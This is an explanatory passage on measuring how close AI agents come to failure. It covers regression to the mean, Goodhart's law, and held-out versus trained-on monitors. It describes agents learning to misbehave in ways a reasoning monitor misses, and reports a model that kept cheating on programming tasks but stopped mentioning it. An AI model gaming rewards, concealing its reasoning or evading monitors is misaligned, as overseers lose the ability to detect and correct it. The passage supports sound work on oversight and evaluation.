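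Near misses can also fall after a company adds a safeguard that does nothing. Suppose 100 companies each expect an average of two near misses a year. By chance, about five companies will have five or more in a given year, averaging 5.4 each. If those companies then install a monitor that has no effect, they will still average about two near misses the following year, an apparent improvement of 63%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To avoid mistaking it for an effect of the monitor, analysts can compare these companies with others that had an equally bad year and changed nothing. Choosing at random which companies install the monitor first would be even better.

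Forecasters face a related difficulty when a warning leads people to prevent the event it predicted. They can give two forecasts, one assuming safeguards stay as they are and one assuming companies strengthen them. A scorer can then use the forecast whose assumption came true.

### When the measure becomes a target

A measure of closeness can stop working once people have a reason to improve the results. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. Suppose an AI company promises to pause development if it finds more than 100 near misses in a quarter. It could stay within that limit by making its agents safer, but it could also search fewer transcripts or reclassify some near misses as routine errors. Outside auditors could check a random sample of runs and compare their results with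 the company's count. The company could also commit to searching a minimum number of transcripts, so that it can't stay within the limit by searching too few.

Tests of capability and behaviour have the same weakness. Anthropic has added tests based on its 2026 incidents to its pre-release checks. Passing them will show that a model no longer makes those mistakes, but it will be weaker evidence about other mistakes, especially if developers choose training methods according to how well models do on these tests. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

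The danger is greater when developers train a model directly on the measure. Suppose a monitor reads an agent's reasoning, and training penalises the agent whenever the monitor detects misbehaviour. The agent can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. The table shows one possible result for 1,000 runs.

| Runs with misbehaviour | Before training | After training |
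|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects it | 90 | 2 |
| The monitor misses it | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

If staff stop every attempt that the monitor detects, only undetected attempts can become failures, and those have risen by 80%. The training still looks like a success because recorded near misses have fallen by 98% and actual misbehaviour by 80%. As in CAST, the treatment has made the outcome worse while improving the warning sign.

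In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks. The model continued to cheat but often stopped mentioning it. Training rewarded whatever escaped the penalty, so the model could learn to do this without a long-term plan to conceal its aims. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide their visible reasoning.

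OpenAI tries not to penalise misaligned reasoning during training, but Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models* reports that the company found it had accidentally graded a limited amount of reasoning while training some released models. Forecasters who use a model's reasoning to judge how close it came to failure therefore need to know whether its developer graded that reasoning, deliberately or not.

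Developers can keep a measure reliable by using it only to find problems. OpenAI has a model read ordinary conversations for signs that the assistant failed the user, including signs the user may not know they are giving. It uses these signs to locate failures and deliberately does not train its models to reduce the signs. When developers do train on one measure, they can keep a second one out of training and compare the two. If the first falls by 98% and the second by only 20%, the model has probably learned to lower the first measure more than to behave well.

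A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers train ten versions of a model and release the one with the fewest near misses on the held-out test, they have selected for good results on that test even though no model trained on it. They can slow this decline by limiting how often they consult the test, by replacing its tasks regularly, or by having an outside organisation run it and report only whether the model passed.
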